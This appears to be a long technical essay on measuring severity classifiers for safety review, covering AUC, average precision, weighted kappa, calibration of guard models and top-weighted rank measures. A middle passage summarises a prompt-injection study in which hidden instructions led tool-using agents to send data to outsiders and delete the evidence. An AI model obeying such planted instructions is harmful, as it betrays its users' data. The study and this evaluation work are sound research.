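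*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) shows that a different base rate can change which classifier looks better. A classifier might put half of the severe conversations at the very top of the list and the other half in the middle. At the base rate of 0.1%, its average precision is 0.50, about ten times that of classifier 1. In a large test set where half of the conversations are severe, it would score about 0.80, while classifier 1, with the same ROC curve as before, would score 0.95. Richardson and colleagues tried subtracting the base rate from the area, dividing by it and rescaling the result, but none of these removed the dependence on the base rate, because its effect differs between classifiers.

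### Which is better for rare events?

Many researchers recommend precision–recall measures when the cases of interest are rare, usually because there are so many negatives that even a queue full of false alarms barely changes the false positive rate. The study of the heart condition made average precision its main measure for this reason and also reported AUC. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (2026), a study of how labelling errors affect training, used average precision, balanced accuracy and recall at fixed false positive rates instead of AUC.

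In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute the general rule that the area under the precision–recall curve is better for rare classes. They found 424 papers that make this claim. Of these, 167 cited nothing for it, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make it.

McDermott and colleagues start from the smallest possible mistake, a severe item ranked directly below a non-severe one. Correcting any such mistake raises AUC by the same amount, but it raises the area under the precision–recall curve more when the mistake is higher up the list. In the example, if a false alarm is at rank 1 and a severe conversation is at rank 2, swapping them raises average precision by 0.05. Moving classifier 2's missed conversation from rank 1,010 to 1,009 raises it by about 0.000001. Either swap adds 0.00001 to AUC. They conclude that the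 choice of metric should depend on which mistakes matter in use, not on how rare the positive cases are.

This is convincing so far, but their practical advice is harder to apply to a review queue. They recommend AUC when misses do great harm, as in cancer screening, because the cases still being missed have low scores and average precision gives those little weight. They recommend the precision–recall area when false positives are expensive and fairness between groups isn't a concern, as when choosing a few molecules for laboratory tests. A severity queue resembles both, since a miss can be terrible but people can read only 100 conversations. The screening advice assumes that the service can lower its threshold until it catches nearly everyone, which reviewers with a fixed reading limit can't do.

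Neither AUC nor average precision gives special weight to the rank where reviewers stop. If classifier 1 moved all ten severe conversations up ten places, to ranks 91 to 100, recall at 100 would rise from 0% to 100%, but AUC would go from 0.990 to 0.991 and average precision from 0.051 to 0.057. Average precision is high only when severe cases come almost first. That ordering matters if reviewers may stop early or if an hour's delay is dangerous, but much less if they always finish the queue.

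McDermott and colleagues also raise a fairness problem. They simulated two groups in which 5% and 1% of people were positive, then repeatedly made small random changes to the ranking and kept the best of 15. Choosing by precision–recall area improved the ranking for the group with more positives and worsened it for the other, while choosing by AUC improved it for both. On four real datasets, the predicted bias was clearer where the groups' positive rates differed more, and the results were mixed where the rates were similar. Severe conversations may well be more common in some languages or age groups, so a team that selects classifiers by average precision should check recall separately for the groups where severe cases are rare.

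In a narrower defense of AUC, Richardson and colleagues simulated classifiers of fixed skill on 10,000 items, with positives making up 1%, 10% or 50%. AUC stayed the same, while the area under the precision–recall curve changed drastically. They see the ROC curve as an estimate of the classifier's skill, and the precision–recall curve as an estimate of its performance on one dataset. Van Calster and colleagues agree that AUC is not misleading when events are rare, but add that no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful.

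Both sides are describing the same facts. A team that runs a queue needs to know how the classifier performs on its own data, and precision, recall and average precision at the real base rate all describe that. If a vendor reports only average precision from a test set where a third of the items are severe, that figure is a poor guide to performance on the queue, whereas AUC would at least carry over.

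### Agreement over a whole ordering

AUC uses human labels that divide the items into severe and non-severe, so it doesn't measure whether the classifier ranks the worst of the severe items above the rest of them. To measure that, the evaluator needs a human ranking of the items and a way to score how well the classifier's ranking agrees with it.

Suppose people have put ten conversations in order from A, the most severe, to J, the mildest. Two classifiers rank the same ten:

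| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
| Ranking X | **C** | **B** | **A** | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
| Ranking Y | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | **J** | **I** | **H** |

Ranking X reverses the order of the three worst conversations, and ranking Y reverses the order of the three mildest. Each ranking has three of its 45 pairs in the wrong order, so Kendall's correlation is (42 − 3)/45, or 0.867, for both.

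Spearman's correlation uses the distance *d* between an item's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1))

In each ranking, two conversations are off by two places and the rest are correctly placed, so Σ*d*² is 8. With *n* at 10, both rankings score 1 − 48/990, or 0.952.

A reviewer with time for two conversations would read C and B under ranking X and miss A, the worst one. Under ranking Y, the reviewer would read A and B. Y's error affects whether H or J comes last, which is unlikely to matter to anyone. With time for three to seven conversations, the reviewer would see the same ones under both rankings, and X's error would only delay reaching A. Kendall's and Spearman's measures don't reflect these differences because they give the same error equal weight at either end of the list. Top-weighted measures such as rank-biased overlap, covered below, do distinguish X from Y.

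Whether AUC distinguishes ranking X from ranking Y depends on which cases people count as severe. If they count only A and B, X has an AUC of 0.875, because it ranks C above both, and Y has an AUC of 1. If they also count C, both rankings have an AUC of 1.

### Weighted kappa and the worst grade

For grades, evaluators often use weighted kappa, which compares the disagreement between two raters with the disagreement that chance would produce:

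κ = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

The expected figure comes from how often each rater uses each grade. In the quadratic version, the penalty is 1 for an error of one level, 4 for two levels and 9 for three. The penalty doesn't depend on where the error falls on the scale, so this version penalizes grading a severe conversation as moderate as much as grading a mild one as harmless.

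Owiredu-Ashley (2026) reported very good kappas in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, a study of the harm done by AI agents that can use tools. The agents worked in a simulated office with email, a calendar and a cloud drive. Attackers hid instructions in the data the agents read, such as to send information to an outside address. Most tests of this kind record only whether the attack succeeded, but Owiredu-Ashley used a scale from L0 to L6 to grade the worst action each agent completed.

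A program with fixed rules assigned the reference grades, using each episode's log and the attacker's stated goal. No human graded the episodes, so the study measures agreement with those rules, not with human judgment. Three language models then graded 188 of the 410 episodes, including all 94 above L0 and a random 94 at L0. They worked from a plain description of the agent's actions and the definitions of the levels, without seeing the program's grades or each other's. The counts below are sums of the study's published figures.

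| Level | Worst outcome | Episodes judged |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | No harmful effect | 94 |
| L1 | Attempted a harmful action, but a control blocked it | 0 |
| L2 | Reversible action affecting only the user | 0 |
| L3 | Irreversible action affecting only the user | 11 |
| L4 | Effect on another party or on shared data | 79 |
| L5 | Gave someone new access or privileges | 1 |
| L6 | A chain of harmful actions of rising severity | 3 |

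Quadratic weighted kappa was 0.90 for GPT-5.5, 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.97 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, all above the 0.8 that the study treats as excellent. Yet every judge graded all three episodes in the top grade, L6, as L4. Three episodes are weak evidence about how language models handle escalation in general, but they clearly show that kappa can be well above the threshold even when a judge recognizes none of the most severe cases.

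The three L6 episodes have little effect on kappa. A judge that matched the program on the other 185 episodes but graded these three as L4 would have a kappa of 0.99. If it graded all three as L0, completely harmless, its kappa would still be 0.93.

Most of that agreement comes from the easy half of the sample. A classifier avoids a large squared error each time it tells a harmless episode from an L4 one, and the sample has plenty of both. On the 94 harmful episodes alone, the judge that graded L6 episodes as L4 would have a kappa of only 0.66. An evaluator who cares about the worst cases should recompute kappa without the harmless episodes and print the full table of reference grades against classifier grades, where the bottom row shows the L6 episodes graded as L4.

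The judges' errors may be partly due to the definition of L6. In the L6 episodes, the agent sent information to an outsider and then deleted the evidence. The study defines L6 as a chain in which severity rises from step to step, but its list of tools puts sending an email to an outsider at L4 and deleting an email at L3. A judge who applied the definition literally could reasonably have stopped at L4. People who grade conversations also run into unclear top grades, and they have no reason to fix the definition when kappa is high.

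The missing grade could also have changed a decision. One defence, which marks outside data so that the agent can tell it from instructions, lowered the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o mini from 48% to 40%. The program graded three in 50 episodes as L5 or L6 with the defence, compared with one in 50 without it. Those counts are too small to show that the defence makes the worst outcomes more likely. But a team relying on the three judges would have had less reason to investigate the increase, because all of the L6 episodes would have appeared in its results as L4.

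### Where AUC is the right measure

AUC is a good choice when nobody yet knows how the classifier will be used. It needs no threshold on the scores, so a team can compare candidates before settling on a review budget. McDermott and colleagues recommend it for this situation, where there is no reason to value fixing one ranking error over another. It also suits comparisons over the full range of scores, such as when several services will use the same classifier with very different cut-offs.

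AUC is also useful because it is stable across base rates. If the number of severe conversations doubles from one month to the next, precision will rise even if the classifier is no better, while AUC should stay about the same. This holds only if the makeup of each group, severe and non-severe, stays similar. A new kind of harm that the classifier scores low will reduce AUC, as it should.

The expected AUC doesn't depend on the share of severe cases, but a single estimate may be far from it when severe cases are rare. In *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026) gave random scores to datasets with different shares of positives. AUC averaged 0.5 at every share, but in the most imbalanced datasets a single run could reach about 0.75 by chance. With ten severe conversations in 10,000, the AUC of random scores has a standard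 deviation of about 0.09.

Some researchers have proposed dropping AUC because people misuse it. *AUC is not the problem*, a reply to one such critique, argues that dropping it without a better replacement would fix nothing, and that there are easy remedies when some thresholds matter more than others. One remedy is partial AUC, but reporting AUC alongside recall at the review budget is simpler and would have revealed classifier 1's weakness immediately.

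Because AUC depends only on order, it can also compare classifiers whose scores are on different scales, such as a probability and a severity score from 0 to 100. For the same reason, it does not show when scores are far too low. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. If someone divided all its probabilities by 100, its AUC would still be 0.91, but doctors who followed the usual 10% threshold would advise even the women at highest risk against advanced surgery.

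## Checking calibration: whether a severity score means what it says

A classifier is calibrated if about 80% of the conversations it scores close to 0.8 are severe, and likewise for other scores. Dividing every probability by 100, as in the tumour example, keeps the cases in order but makes the probabilities wrong.

### Reliability diagrams, calibration error and the Brier score

To check calibration, an evaluator sorts conversations into bins by predicted probability, then compares the average probability in each bin with the share that humans judged severe. A reliability diagram plots the predicted probability on the horizontal axis and the share judged severe on the vertical axis. Scores are calibrated in bins whose points fall on the diagonal and too high in bins whose points fall below it. If the human labels come from a stratified sample, the evaluator applies the sampling weights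 here too.

Suppose a classifier gives the 10,000 conversations just three different scores. As before, seven of the ten severe ones are in its top 100.

| Stated probability | Conversations | Severe cases implied | Severe cases found | Rate found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 18 | 6 | 0.3 |
| 0.0125 | 80 | 1 | 1 | 0.0125 |
| 0.0003 | 9,900 | 3 | 3 | 0.0003 |
| **All** | 10,000 | 22 | 10 | 0.001 |

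Two of the three points are on the diagonal. The third is at 0.9 across and 0.3 up, far below it.

Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the items:

ECE = Σ (*n<sub>b</sub>*/*N*) × |*p<sub>b</sub>* − *r<sub>b</sub>*|

Here *n<sub>b</sub>* is the number of conversations in bin *b*, *N* is the total number of conversations, *p<sub>b</sub>* is the average stated probability and *r<sub>b</sub>* is the rate of severe cases humans found. Only the top bin has a gap between *p<sub>b</sub>* and *r<sub>b</sub>*, so the ECE is 20/10,000 × 0.6, or 0.0012. The ECE is very low even though the scores imply 18 severe cases among those 20 conversations and humans found six. A program that scored every conversation zero would have a slightly lower ECE of 0.001.

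The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a severe conversation and 0 for any other, so lower is better. This classifier gets 0.00154, which is worse than the 0.00100 for a program that gives every conversation the base rate. If the evaluator replaced the 0.9 with 0.3, the classifier's score would fall to 0.00082. The classifier and the base-rate program would then both be calibrated, so the remaining difference between their scores would come from the classifier's ability to tell conversations apart. Because the Brier score depends on both calibration and this ability, scikit-learn's *Probability calibration* warns that a lower score does not always mean better calibration.

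### Calibration and ranking are independent

The base-rate program is perfectly calibrated, because it gives every conversation a 0.1% probability of being severe and 0.1% of them are. It is also useless for a review queue, because identical scores can't rank the conversations. Conversely, squaring a calibrated classifier's probabilities would keep their order but make them too low, turning 0.9 into 0.81 and 0.3 into 0.09.

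A grader can rank cases well and still be poorly calibrated. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compared a language model's ratings of computer code with a person's. The two ranked the code similarly, with a correlation of 0.77, but the gap between raw and cleaned-up code was 2.8 times as large in the model's ratings, a disagreement that rank correlation alone would have missed. The study had one human rater and 20 pairs, which isn't enough to determine whether the model or the person was wrong.

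### What studies of guard models found

Guard models are language models that classify prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine of them on 12 public datasets. They rescaled the probabilities each guard assigned to its two labels so that they added up to 1. The best average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for responses (MD-Judge), and the worst was about 28% for both. Several guards were more than 90% confident in most of their predictions. On prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%.

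Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, repeated the exercise with 13 guards. Two of them, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, were also in the earlier study, and one was the researchers' own LLaDA-Guard, which compares how well a text fits the label "unsafe" with how well it fits "safe". Three of the results show ranking and calibration diverging:

| Guard model | Area under the precision–recall curve | ECE | Brier score |
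|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.94 | 13.8% | 0.113 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.93 | 8.8% | 0.085 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.87 | 9.5% | 0.098 |

Qwen3Guard was the best of the 13 classifiers at ranking unsafe items, but its probabilities were less reliable than those of Llama Guard 3, which was much worse at ranking.

Calibration can also get much worse when the format changes. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested guards on logs of AI agents' actions and on policies that the user supplies. All six public guards had an ECE above 30% on at least one of the three test sets. The researchers trained their own small guard on the same cases rewritten in several formats, with a penalty for misplaced confidence, and its ECE averaged 7.9%. Removing the penalty changed its F1 scores by about two points at most but raised its ECE by 19 to 28 points.

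Comparing ECE between papers is risky. On the same OpenAI moderation dataset, Pham and colleagues reported 4.5% for the smallest Qwen3Guard model, while Lek and colleagues reported 28.8%. Lek and colleagues ran the model in its strict mode, which may explain part of the difference.

These studies also compute ECE from the guard's confidence in whichever label it chose. A score of 0.1 for "unsafe" and a score of 0.9 both count as 90% confidence, so they share a bin and their errors can cancel. For example, 120 conversations might score 0.1, with none severe, and another 20 might score 0.9, with six severe. The guard is then right about 126 of 140, or 90%, so its calibration error is zero, even though the scores add up to 30 expected severe conversations and there are only six. For a severity classifier, evaluators should use the two-class version of ECE in *An Entropic Metric for Measuring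 Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025), which compares the predicted probability of the positive class with the actual rate of positives.

Calibration also depends on the base rate, which is a more serious problem for rare harms. Suppose half of a test set is severe and a score of 0.9 is correct there, so that nine conversations with that score are severe for every harmless one. In the 10,000 conversations, harmless ones outnumber severe ones by 999 to one. If the conversations within each group are otherwise similar, a score of 0.9 now goes with nine severe conversations for every 999 harmless ones, or a probability of 0.9%. This change in base rate would not affect AUC. LLaDA-Guard's formula for turning its score into a probability assumes equal numbers of safe and unsafe items, so it would need to be corrected for the actual base rate.

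### How the average hides the top

In the example of three scores, ECE is tiny because 99.8% of the conversations are in bins with no gap. *Calibrating the Predictions for Top-N Recommendations* (Sato, 2024) found the same effect in a video recommendation system. The system's ECE was 0.001 over all items but 0.070 over the 20 items it ranked highest for each user. Most items had predictions below 0.1, so they dominated the average. In the middle of the probability range, errors on the top items also cancelled out errors in the opposite direction on the rest.

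The most direct remedy is to compute ECE only within the top stratum. For the 100 conversations that reviewers read, the weight of the faulty bin rises from 20/10,000 to 20/100, and ECE rises from 0.0012 to 0.12. The error is easier to see in counts, since the scores imply 19 severe conversations in the queue and reviewers find seven.

Another remedy is to put the same number of conversations in each bin. Bins of equal width, such as 0.7 to 0.8, may contain only two or three conversations when high scores are rare. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), equal-count bins give less biased estimates, but the bins can crowd into one part of the scale. With ten bins of 1,000 conversations each, the 20 with a score of 0.9 would share a bin with 980 others, and the gap would shrink from 60 percentage points to 1.2. The bins therefore have to be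 small, and five bins of 20 within the top 100 would work here.

Some evaluators report the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.6 in the example. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests it for uses where an average must not hide a large error. *Socrates Loss* (2026) leaves it out because sparse bins make it unstable. For example, a bin containing only one harmless conversation, scored 0.75, has a gap of 0.75 however good the classifier is. Setting a minimum bin size makes the maximum more useful.

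### Calibration for ordered grades

A graded classifier may give a probability for each grade, such as 50% harmless, 30% mild, 15% moderate and 5% severe for one conversation. *Risk prediction models for discrete ordinal outcomes* (Edlinger, Van Smeden and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to check such predictions, using heart disease with five degrees of severity as a case study. The first checks the probability of each grade separately, and the second checks the probability of reaching each threshold, such as "moderate or worse", which is 20% (15% + 5%) for this conversation. The threshold version suits most safety work, because services usually act on everything at or above a certain grade.

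Each threshold needs its own check, as a made-up set of totals for the 10,000 conversations shows:

| Threshold | Cases implied by the probabilities | Cases humans found |
|---|---|---|
| Mild or worse | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Moderate or worse | 110 | 100 |
| Severe | 22 | 10 |

The classifier predicts more than twice as many severe cases as humans found, yet with grades numbered from 0 to 3, the average predicted grade would be 0.113 and the average human grade 0.111.

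Totals can also match by accident, so Edlinger and colleagues fit a line at each threshold:

log-odds(human grade is *k* or higher) = *a* + *b* × log-odds(stated probability of *k* or higher)

Perfect calibration gives *a* = 0 and a slope of *b* = 1. A slope below 1 means the stated probabilities are too extreme. With the slope fixed at 1, a negative *a* means they are too high overall. In the researchers' simulations, models that assumed each predictor has the same effect at every threshold often gave poor risk estimates when that assumption was false, even with a lot of data. A correction that works for mild cases may therefore fail for severe ones.

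If a classifier outputs only a grade, the evaluator can list the human grades for every item the classifier graded severe, then do the same for each other grade. If it outputs a score from 0 to 100, the evaluator can average the human ratings in each band of scores. *CORDIAL* (2026) compares a language model's grades to readings from a noisy sensor, with systematic errors such as an offset (every grade too high or too low) and a wrong gain (differences between items too large or too small). Either error can leave the ranking of items unchanged.

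### What recalibration can and cannot repair

Recalibration uses human labels to convert raw scores into better ones. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds of every score by one number, *T*. If *T* is 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75. No temperature can bring it below 0.5, so temperature scaling can't turn the 0.9 in the example into the correct 0.3. Platt scaling can, because it also adds a constant. Isotonic regression is even more flexible because it can fit any curve that never falls as the raw score rises.

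Na (2026) reduced a guard's ECE from 4.3% to 1.5% with a single temperature in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*. Liu and colleagues had less success when they fitted the temperature on one dataset and applied it to the others. WildGuard's average ECE on prompts fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%, and MD-Judge's average on responses rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

Recalibrating on all items can even increase the error among the top-ranked ones. In one of Sato's tests, on film ratings, isotonic regression fitted to all items raised the error among each user's top 20 from 0.075 to 0.177. Fitting a separate correction for each group of ranks reduced it to 0.026. A team scoring severity could do something similar for its top 100 conversations if it had enough labels for them.

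Na found that 99.8% of the scores from a guard that reasons in writing before answering were at 0 or 1. Recalibration could change what those two values mean, but it couldn't rank the conversations scored 1 by severity, because they all have the same score.

The clearest case of this limit is *T-IMPACT* (Singh, Yadav and Singh, 2026), a benchmark of manipulated news posts. It defines severity as how much an edit to a picture or caption changes the likely interpretation of the post. A formula scores each edit on five factors, such as the importance of the altered object and whether the new version contradicts the old. Three people rated 500 of the manipulated posts, and the researchers used isotonic regression to calibrate the formula's scores to those ratings.

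| | Mean absolute error | Spearman correlation | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.330 | 0.025 | −0.012 |
| Recalibrated score | 0.258 | 0.115 | 0.035 |
| Human ceiling | 0.291 | 0.428 | 0.383 |

The human row compares each rater with the average of the other two. The recalibrated score has a lower mean absolute error than a human rater, but its rank correlation with the human ratings is barely better than random.

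Singh and colleagues attribute the lower error to scores being compressed towards the middle of the scale, where most ratings are. Isotonic regression replaces each raw score with the average human rating of items with similar scores. The raw scores had almost no relation to the ratings, so those averages were probably similar for high and low scores, which would make the fitted curve nearly flat. A flat curve avoids large errors without separating mild edits from severe ones. If people rate five posts 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, a program that always answers 0.5 has a mean error of 0.12. A second person who orders the posts correctly but rates each one 0.2 higher has a mean error of 0.20.

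The small rise in correlation after recalibration, from 0.025 to 0.115, is not evidence that the score now identifies severe edits. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two items, but it can give them the same score, and Lightrun's *Isotonic calibration changes rank-based test metrics values* describes how these ties change rank-based measures.

Compression is especially harmful at the top of the scale, because scores that stay near the middle rarely reach the cut-off for "high". In the same benchmark, the vision-language model LLaVA had the lowest mean error of the three models prompted for a severity rating, but 99% of its ratings were lower than the benchmark's.

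### When calibration is the main requirement

A fixed threshold needs calibrated scores, though a review queue can work without them. If a service suspends accounts at 0.8 because it will accept one wrong suspension in five, 14 of 20 suspensions would be wrong with the classifier in the first example. FlexGuard's cut-offs of 20, 40 and 60 also depend on those scores matching human judgments of severity. A team can choose its cut-off from labelled data instead of relying on the stated probability, but it then has to check that a score's meaning doesn't change.

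Counts of severe harm over time also depend on calibration. Adding up the probabilities in the first example gives 22 severe conversations, while correcting the 0.9 to 0.3 gives the true count of ten. The same correction will give the right total next month only if 30% of conversations scored 0.9 are still severe. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) examines this assumption that the calibration curve is stable, using toxic comments on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube as its example. It finds that estimates from classifiers with more predictive power are less sensitive to violations of such assumptions.

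Replacing the classifier can also make new scores incomparable with old ones. *Rating the Raters* (2026) found that all the language models it tested called comments hateful more readily than the median human did, but that more capable models did so less readily than weaker ones. A platform that upgraded its classifier might therefore measure a drop in hate speech when the comments had not changed. To prevent this, it can run both classifiers on the same human-labelled sample before it switches.

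A grader may also be calibrated for one AI model's output and not for another's, which can distort comparisons between them. Liu and colleagues found that WildGuard's expected calibration error (ECE) was 9.2% on responses from the chatbot Qwen and 37.3% on those from Koala. ECE doesn't show the direction of the error, but if WildGuard overstates harm for only one of the chatbots, that chatbot will look more dangerous than it is.

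Miscalibrated scores can also misstate the size of a difference between models. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of language models scored other models' diagnoses about one point lower on a five-point scale than expert panels did. After isotonic recalibration, the difference between the best and worst model shrank from 29% to 13%. Part of that drop is arithmetic, since the same gap is a smaller percentage of a higher score, and part may be the compression seen in T-IMPACT. An evaluator who wants to say that one chatbot produces twice as many severe responses as another needs human labels for a sample of responses from each.

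## Computing top-weighted rank measures

A well-calibrated classifier can still rank the worst conversations badly, and Kendall's and Spearman's correlations may not show it. Each correlation was the same for rankings X and Y, although X reverses the three worst conversations and Y reverses the three mildest. Top-weighted measures score X lower than Y because they give more weight to disagreement near the top.

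The error a safety team probably fears most is a severe case ranked far down the list, and neither X nor Y contains it. Two more rankings of the same ten conversations each misplace one conversation and keep the other nine in the right order. Ranking Z puts the worst conversation last, and ranking W puts the mildest one first.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
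| Humans | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
| Ranking X | **C** | **B** | **A** | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
| Ranking Y | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | **J** | **I** | **H** |
| Ranking Z (miss) | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | **A** |
| Ranking W (false alarm) | **J** | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I |

Z and W each have nine of the 45 pairs in the wrong order, so Kendall's correlation is 0.6 for both.

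### Overlap of the top k

The simplest measure compares the first *k* items on each list and ignores the rest:

overlap at *k* = items in both top-*k* lists / *k*

If humans judge exactly *k* conversations to be severe, this measure equals both recall at *k* and precision at *k*. It is easy to explain, and *k* can be set to the number of conversations reviewers have time to read.

For ranking X, the overlap is 0 at *k* = 1, 0.5 at *k* = 2 and 1 from *k* = 3 on. For ranking Y, it is 1 everywhere except at *k* = 8, where it is 7/8, and *k* = 9, where it is 8/9. Y is better at *k* = 2, the two are equal at *k* = 3, and X is better at *k* = 8. An evaluator who tries several values of *k* can report any of these results.

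The measure also gives full marks to a list with the right items in reverse order, an objection that Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson (2008) raise in *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval*. The score doesn't depend on which item is missing, either. At *k* = 3, Z and W both score 2/3, but Z's top three lacks A, the worst conversation, while W's lacks only C.

### Rank-biased overlap

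Rank-biased overlap (RBO) avoids the choice of a single *k* by averaging the overlap over every depth, with more weight on the first ones. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, introduced it for comparing lists such as the results of two search engines. The formula is:

RBO = (1 − *p*) × Σ *p*<sup>*d*−1</sup> × *A<sub>d</sub>*

*A<sub>d</sub>* is the agreement at depth *d*, the share of the first *d* items that the two lists have in common. The sum runs over depths from 1 to infinity. The evaluator chooses the persistence *p*, a number between 0 and 1, and a smaller *p* puts more weight on the first ranks.

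The weights model a reader who, after each item, continues to the next with probability *p* and otherwise stops. If *p* is 0.8, 20% of readers stop after the first item, 16% after the second, and 12.8% after the third. RBO is the average overlap these readers would find between the two lists, down to the rank where they stop.

An item that belongs at the top lowers the agreement at every depth until it appears. In ranking X, A is at rank 3, so it lowers the agreement only at depths 1 and 2. In ranking Z, A is missing from the first nine depths, so the agreement rises slowly from 0 at depth 1 to 1/2, 2/3 and eventually 8/9 at depth 9.

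#### Adapting RBO to a finite list

Webber and colleagues wanted a measure for incomplete lists that share only some items. Search results are an example, since nobody sees the end of the list and two engines return different pages. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, name several other top-weighted measures, including AP correlation and Vigna's weighted Kendall (both described below), and note that none can compare lists that share only some items.

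A validation set, by contrast, has a fixed number of conversations, and the human list and the classifier's list contain the same ones. An evaluator who applies the original formula must therefore decide how to handle depths beyond the last item.

Simply stopping at depth ten is wrong, because the first ten weights add up to only 0.893 at *p* = 0.8, so two identical lists would score 0.893. Letting the sum run on, with agreement at 1 for all later depths, gives X 0.720 and Y 0.991. But 0.107 of each score then comes from agreement at depths that don't exist. The better solution is to divide by the sum of the weights that are used, which is 1 − *p<sup>n</sup>* for a list of *n* items:

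finite RBO = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *p<sup>n</sup>*) × Σ *p*<sup>*d*−1</sup> × *A<sub>d</sub>*, with *d* from 1 to *n*

The table shows the calculation for ten conversations with *p* at 0.8.

| Depth | Weight | Agreement, X | Agreement, Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.224 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.179 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3–7 | 0.482 in total | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.047 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 9 | 0.038 | 1 | 0.889 |
| 10 | 0.030 | 1 | 1 |
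| **Finite RBO** | | **0.686** | **0.990** |

X loses all of the first weight and half of the second, while Y loses an eighth of one small weight and a ninth of another.

This finite version comes from Kriebel's 2024 bachelor's thesis, *On Rank-Biased Overlap with Finite and Conjoint Domains*. Kriebel generated 10,000 pairs of artificial rankings from a pool of 1,000 items, treated part of each ranking as unseen, and compared the finite version with ordinary RBO. The finite version gave the same score or a lower one, with an average gap of 0.0015 at *p* = 0.8, 0.01 at 0.9 and 0.05 at 0.95. The largest gap at *p* = 0.95 was 0.33.

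Kriebel suggests two explanations for the gaps in the thesis, the new weights and the assumptions about how the unseen items overlap. The assumptions must account for nearly all of the gaps, because with 1,000 items *p<sup>n</sup>* is practically zero even at *p* = 0.95, and dividing the weights by 1 − *p<sup>n</sup>* changes almost nothing. The gaps are therefore a poor guide to results on a fully labelled validation set.

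For complete lists, renormalising divides the shortfall from a perfect 1 by 1 − *p<sup>n</sup>*, compared with continuing the sum past the end of the list. With ten conversations, the shortfall becomes 1.12 times as large at *p* = 0.8 and 2.5 times as large at *p* = 0.95, where X falls from 0.926 to 0.816. With 10,000 conversations, there is no visible difference at either value. Renormalising never changes which of two classifiers scores higher on the same list, but it does change the score, so a published RBO on a short list should come with the formula used.

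An RBO of 0 means that two lists share no items, not that they are unrelated, because RBO is not a correlation. Two rankings of the same finite list therefore always score above 0. A complete reversal of the ten conversations scores 0.157.

### AP correlation

AP correlation is a variant of Kendall's correlation that Yilmaz and colleagues based on average precision. It starts from a small random experiment. Pick any item on the classifier's list except the first, then pick one of the items above it, and check whether humans also put that second item higher. The probability that they do, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, is the AP correlation:

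τ<sub>AP</sub> = 2/(*n* − 1) × Σ *C*(*i*)/(*i* − 1) − 1, with *i* from 2 to *n*

*C*(*i*) is the number of items above rank *i* that humans also place above the item at rank *i*.

In ranking X, the only item above B at rank 2 is C, which should be below it, so rank 2 contributes 0. Rank 3 also contributes 0, because both items above A should be below it. The seven ranks from 4 to 10 contribute 1 each, so X scores 2 × 7/9 − 1, or 0.556. In ranking Y, ranks 2 to 8 contribute 1 each, rank 9 contributes 7/8 and rank 10 contributes 7/9, so Y scores 0.923.

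Each rank counts equally in the average, but a rank near the top has few items above it. One wrong pair therefore removes all of rank 2's contribution but only a ninth of rank 10's. The weights follow from the experiment, so there is no parameter to choose.

Yilmaz and colleagues prove that AP correlation equals Kendall's correlation on average if errors are spread evenly down the list. AP correlation tends to be lower if errors concentrate near the top and higher if they concentrate near the bottom. X and Y both have a Kendall's correlation of 0.867, but their AP correlations are 0.556 and 0.923.

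The difference also appears in real data. Yilmaz and colleagues ranked the systems entered in one year of TREC, a series of search engine evaluations, first using the full set of human relevance judgments and then using judgments of only the first document each system returned. For the whole list, Kendall's correlation between the two rankings was 0.733 and AP correlation was 0.609. Kendall's correlation was 0.955 among the ten worst systems but −0.378 among the ten best, which means that more pairs of the best systems were in opposite order in the two rankings than in the same order.

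In another year's data, Kendall's correlation was 0.954, above the 0.9 at which search researchers often treat two rankings as equivalent. But the system that the cheaper judgments ranked first was actually the eleventh best. AP correlation was lower, at 0.864, but not low enough to cause much concern, and an evaluator would still have to look at the top of the list to find the problem.

#### A missed case and a false alarm

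AP correlation depends on which list the evaluator goes down, and the usual choice is a poor fit for safety work. It gives ranking Z a higher score (0.778) than ranking X (0.556), even though Z puts the worst conversation, A, last. A reviewer with time for three conversations would see A if they followed X but not if they followed Z.

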